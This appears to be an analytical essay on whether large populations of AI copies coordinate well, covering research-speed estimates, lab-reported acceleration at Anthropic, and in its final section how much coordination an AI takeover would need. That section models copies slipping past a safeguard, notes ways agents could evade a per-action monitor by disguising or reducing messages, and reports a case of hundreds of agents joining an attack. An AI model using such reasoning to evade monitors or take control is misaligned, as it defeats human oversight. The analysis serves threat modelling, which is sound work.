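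Trammell thinks copies may be much easier to coordinate than people. This could raise the ceiling a long way in one jump, but he sees no reason to think the ceiling would disappear. To test this, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period and noting the group size at which added agents mostly duplicate work. Existing experiments with up to 100 agents don't settle the question because few of their tasks resembled research.

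### Faster copies and more copies

Running each copy faster avoids the diminishing returns from adding more copies. If *N* copies each work *s* times as fast as a person, their effective labour is *s* · *N*^λ. Suppose a laboratory can run either a million copies at human speed or 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed. If λ is 0.5, the million copies are equivalent to 1,000 workers and the 20,000 faster copies to about 7,100. Fast copies also shorten the serial steps that limit a group under Amdahl's law. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of speed, because chips run copies more efficiently at lower speeds and a fast copy still has to wait for experiments to finish.

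Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment compares three companies that have the same total amount of computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability of staff | Nobody above the present median | As at a future leading AI company | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who each do 50 years of work in a year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need a tenth of a year or less to match SlowCorp's progress. They argue that if losing that much time and talent would slow research at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up by at least about as much. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

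Most of AutomatedCorp's extra labour comes from speed. The longer working time multiplies labour by 50 and the larger staff multiplies it by 3.2, for a total of 160 times as much before any allowance for talent. A twentyfold gain in progress is far smaller than that, presumably because the company has no more computing power for its experiments.

The argument fails if gaining labour helps much less than losing it hurts. A week may be too short to start a serious project, which would make SlowCorp a misleading comparison. AI companies have also fitted their methods to their current mix of people and chips. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times as much might hardly improve it.

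They doubt that AI research is so finely balanced, because the computing power it uses grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. A sceptic can reply that researchers used much of this power for larger experiments, so the number of experiments a company can run at close to the largest scale may have grown far less. If progress depends on that number, the history provides little evidence about what happens when labour grows faster than it does.

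Greenblatt and Lifland also take some of the coordination advantage for granted in their thought experiment. Their fifty-fold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock and some allowance for copies being better at coordinating and sharing knowledge. They assume, too, that someone has solved the problem of copies thinking too much alike.

### What laboratories report

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it could complete most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. It did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured.

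If each agent could replace a human researcher, 30,000 of them would count as 22 workers at an exponent of 0.3, 173 at 0.5 and about 1,360 at 0.7. AI's effect on Anthropic's progress has so far been modest by comparison. In September, the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling of the pace of research due to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

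An outside estimate followed in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, close to the system card's finding.

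The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

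Even if the pace has doubled, the gap between 30,000 agents and a doubling is poor evidence that agents coordinate badly. There are several other explanations:

- Most agents assist people. Staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous work, so an agent that is fixing a bug shouldn't count as another researcher.
- People have to check the results. The Decoder reports that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, and that an eightfold rise in the amount of code overstated the gain in productivity.
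- Claude's judgement is weaker than its technical skill. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a remaining gap in deciding which goals to pursue.
- Experiments need chips and time, and agents can propose far more of them than a company can run.
- As ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more effort just to keep up its old pace.

Forecasters also disagree about how much faster people would have to work to double progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times, and suggests that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight. Anthropic's estimate works out at about 40. If progress rises as a fixed power of working speed, the exponents are 0.43, 0.33 and 0.19. None of these includes losses from adding colleagues, because the number of workers stays the same. Blaming coordination for the whole gap would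 therefore wrongly count diminishing returns to working speed as coordination losses.

A company could measure the coordination cost more directly by changing the number of agents on comparable projects while holding staff and computing power fixed. Surveys can't replace this kind of test. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because the whole company may not speed up as much as one employee does.

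### How much coordination a takeover would need

A population of AI copies could work inefficiently as a research team and still be dangerous if overpowering people took little coordination. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has argued that it might, pointing out that the Spanish conquistadors colonized large parts of the Americas while fighting one another. In 1520, Hernán Cortés had to leave the Aztec capital to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him. The conquerors of Peru fought a civil war in which Francisco Pizarro's side executed his former partner, Diego de Almagro.

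The conquistadors also had many local allies who had their own quarrels with the Aztec and Inca rulers, and European diseases weakened their opponents. The conquistadors' success is therefore better evidence that quarrelling attackers can beat a divided enemy than that they can beat a united one.

Kokotajlo also asks what would happen if billions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann were working on servers around the world and decided that they should be in charge. The person he was debating doubted that the copies would decide anything collectively, since cooperating is not trivial even with a near-copy of oneself, and most copies might end up working for their creators or closest collaborators. Anthropic's experiment, in which copies with incompatible instructions obstructed one another, lends this reply some support. But METR reported in August 2026 that some 700 of about 1,200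 OpenAI agents had joined a single attack.

The amount of coordination needed depends on the plan. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past a safeguard, and only one has to succeed. If their chances are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 30,000 copies succeeds without any communication between them. However, copies that share a weakness may all fail at the same point. A plan that needs 20 groups to succeed on the same morning is much harder. The groups have to agree on the morning, and even if each independently has a 90% chance of success, all 20 succeed only 12% of the time.

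They would have to do this without people noticing. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action by Anthropic's internal agents before they carry it out, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. Agents could try to evade such a monitor by sending fewer messages or disguising them, but either would make it harder to share plans and correct mistakes.

Human opponents would face both kinds of coordination cost. They would have to work out what was happening, agree that it was an attack and decide who should respond, which would be difficult even if they all wanted the same thing. Their interests would also conflict. A company might hide an incident from its investors, and each government might want its rivals to shut down their systems first.

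A forecast that applies the parallelization exponent only to the copies makes people look stronger than they are. Suppose a million copies face 10,000 equally able people, a ratio of 100 to 1. With an exponent of 0.5 on both sides, the copies' advantage in effective labour is 10 to 1. If conflicts of interest lower the people's exponent to 0.4, the advantage rises to 25 to 1. An exponent meant for research is only a rough guide to strength in a conflict, and it leaves out what each side controls at the start. People who still control the data centres might need to agree only to switch the machines off, but they would have to agree before the copies had spread elsewhere.
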